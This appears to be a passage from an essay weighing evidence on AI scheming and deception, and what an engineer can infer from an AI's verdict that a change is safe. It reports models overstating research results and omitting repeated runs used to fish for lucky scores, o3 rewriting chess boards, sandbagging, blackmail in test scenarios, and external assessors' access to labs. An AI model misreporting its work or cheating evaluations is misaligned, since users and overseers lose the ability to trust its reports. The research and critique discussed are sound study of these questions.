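*Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by Summerfield and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the fullest criticism of research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her teachers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but they had no record of how often she produced two signs that made no sense together. Herbert Terrace later filmed his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without noticing, and that one of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

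Some famous evidence for scheming looks weaker under the same scrutiny. Many people have heard that GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. It was a researcher who suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher who operated the browser. In another study, models secretly underperformed on questions about dangerous subjects, but the experimenters had instructed them to, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model that plays an unexpected move may just be bad at chess. (The same study found that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating.)

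The critics also think the stories make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. If researchers tell a model to solve every problem at all costs and then tell it to shut down, the instructions conflict, and sometimes the model will follow the first. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider it dangerous. In a well-known experiment where models blackmailed an employee, the scenario had closed off other ways of reaching the goal. The critics compare a model in such a scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't reveal his own character.

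An anecdote can show that something happens, though not how often, and some of the researchers claimed no more than that. Later work also meets many of the critics' demands. MASK compares a pressured condition with a neutral one, and the study of covert actions counted them across more than 180 situations. Some of the evidence now comes from real events rather than invented stories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer worked. The engineer can do without disputed words like "pretending", because a false "safe" that reliably serves the system's goal harms her whether or not the system is pretending.

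The critics are right about frequency, though. How a model behaves in a story written to tempt it is poor evidence of how it behaves when an engineer asks about valves, so she shouldn't use a rate from such a study as *q*. Signs that a situation is a test could also make a model look more honest than it is, much as a trainer's unconscious cues made Nim look cleverer than he was.

### Write-ups that overstated their results

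In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a case in which nobody had set out to provoke dishonesty. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a method for training AI. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a technique that would beat a strong existing one. They used a method that human researchers had recently published, and that neither model had seen, as the standard of comparison.

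Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, but both models wrote up their work as a success. When they couldn't make progress, they had repeated almost identical training runs so that some would score well by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some measures, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also overstated how new their methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, probably knew the human method from its training data and built its own entry on part of it. Astra didn't mention this in its account, although it had searched the code for the method's name.

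This could reflect a motive or only error, but the records of the models' work rule out the simplest kind of error. Both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Yet the write-ups contained little that was strictly false. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision while every stated fact is true, and the write-ups fit that description well.

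But a model that noted the problem while running experiments may not have considered that note when it wrote its report many steps later. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The direction of the errors counts against confusion, because a confused author should sometimes undersell the work, and these write-ups oversold both the results and the novelty. That doesn't establish a wish to mislead, since human researchers also present weak results in a good light, and a model trained on millions of their papers may have learned that research reports claim success. Telling the model beforehand that a frank report of failure would earn full marks could help separate these explanations. If the write-ups then became frank, the model had probably been overstating its work to earn reward, whereas if they didn't, habit or incoherence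 would be more likely.

Two models on one task are too few to estimate a rate, but the engineer can still learn something from the result without knowing the explanation. Both models wrote that their methods worked when the methods hardly worked or didn't work at all, so the claim was very weak evidence from either. If the AI system had written her change itself, she should trust its verdict that the change was safe less than the same verdict on a stranger's program, because it would be reporting on its own work. She should also read the record of what the system tried instead of its summary, as Epoch's researchers did.

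### What outside assessors may see and publish

The engineer can't read the records of the system's training, but since autumn 2026 a few outsiders can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a precedent earlier that year with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing starts too late if it examines only the finished model. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, others depend on the company's own procedures, and a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

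Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that the team has company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

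A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether it could be detected from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a few models, their unedited reasoning and some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's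 board will receive the full findings.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

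These reports could help the engineer because the developer can only guess what its system aims at. Assessors can look at what training rewarded and compare how a model behaves when it seems to expect a check with how it behaves when it doesn't. What they learn about one copy of a model also applies to hers. The ban on reporting about internal models matters less to her than it may seem, because she uses a released one, although a new kind of misbehaviour may well appear inside the company first.

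An assessor's report is still testimony, and a hearer can ask about the assessor's interests too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, and any assessor who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. The best protection is the assessors' right to describe their own limits. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A reader can then draw conclusions from a refusal, just as a car buyer can when a salesman won't show her the inspection report. But even a complete report will describe how a particular version of a model behaves on whole classes of tasks, so she can't learn from it whether the answer about her valves was honest.

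### Fluent and courteous speech

If evidence about motives is hard to get, people will judge the system by how it talks. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that their ordinary defences against bad information fail when they do this. Its central idea is the "honest non-signal". An AI system really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities take it almost no effort, so they don't carry the information they would in a person. Magnus made a similar point about fluency, which people usually acquire along with knowledge of a subject. The point applies to helpfulness too, since a consultant who patiently answers a tenth question is giving up time, and his patience therefore carries information about him.

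The paper suggests four reasons a hearer could fail to notice this. Fluent text is easy to take in whether or not there is understanding behind it. The system sounds competent and trustworthy even though it has nothing at stake. Users may even rely on the system to evaluate its own answer, for instance by asking whether it is sure. Training also pushes systems towards agreeing with people. The paper speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others.

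Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, explains in more detail what goes wrong. Like Goldberg, Kubsch thinks that people automatically check whether a claim fits what they already know. When it doesn't, they sometimes act on the warning and sometimes let a confident tone override it. Kubsch also cites evidence that AI systems often make errors. In one audit, doctors judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. In a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, 44.5 per cent of the references were invented. But the engineer might be willing to heed a warning and never get one, because "safe" fits everything she believes about her program.

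The experiments so far support parts of the hypothesis. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated fluent falsehoods at 6.28 on average and true statements at 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that fluency hides falsehood, though a study of that size could easily miss a modest ability to tell true statements from false ones. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into online teams with 786 people, who couldn't tell which teammates were AI. They relied on speed, fluency and whether a teammate sounded scripted, which were only weakly related to whether the teammate was AI, although other cues in the conversations let a computer classify the teammates very accurately. This study is less relevant to the engineer, who already knows she is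 talking to a machine, because it tested whether people could judge who was human rather than who was honest.

Apparent neutrality may matter more to a car buyer than politeness. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) argues that people who see others as biased or unreliable transfer their trust to AI systems that seem neutral. A buyer who distrusts salesmen might therefore ask a chatbot about a car. This is a bad inference, because a chatbot that earns no commission may still be biased.

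Hugo Mercier, who helped develop the theory of epistemic vigilance, has since argued that people are generally harder to fool than most of us think, and more likely to reject something true than to accept something false. People may also become less impressed by polished writing once they have all seen polished nonsense. They would then lose a sign of competence but not a reliable way to detect lies, since people detect human lies from a speaker's manner only slightly better than by guessing. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition, especially in the most important case, when the AI is confidently wrong.

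### Why no single figure will do for *q*

The rates in the table run from 0.3 per cent to almost 87 per cent, but none of them is the engineer's *q*, the probability that this system would call this change safe whether or not it is safe. The studies measured how often particular models behaved in particular ways across a chosen set of situations, and a different set would have given a different number.

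Average rates of deception are misleading here even when the sample of conversations is realistic. OpenAI found GPT-5 being deceptive in 2.1 per cent of typical conversations. As a purely hypothetical illustration, the average would also be about 2.1 per cent if nine in ten conversations were routine and had a deception rate of only 0.1 per cent, while the rest had a rate of 20 per cent. On those figures, if the engineer's question is routine, *q* is 0.001, and an answer of "safe" from a system that is otherwise 95 per cent accurate has a likelihood ratio of almost 19. Otherwise, *q* is 0.2 and the ratio is 4.

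Her question would fall in the other tenth because she can't check the answer, she plainly hopes for one answer over the other, and her approval may be what training rewarded. If she asks for the capital of Chad, none of this applies and she can treat *q* as close to zero. If she asks the system to judge a change it wrote itself, Epoch's findings suggest a higher *q* than for someone else's change. She can lower *q* a little by hiding which answer she wants. An assessor's finding that this version of the system behaves the same whether or not it expects a check would lower it more. She would have to start the estimate again for a new version of the system or a different hidden instruction from the developer.

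To be 99 per cent sure that the change was safe before running the program, she would need *q* to be below 2.4 per cent, even if the system were infallible. GPT-5's average of 2.1 per cent would only just meet that standard. If the system were 95 per cent accurate, the same *q* would leave her 97 per cent sure, with about one chance in 32 that the change is dangerous.
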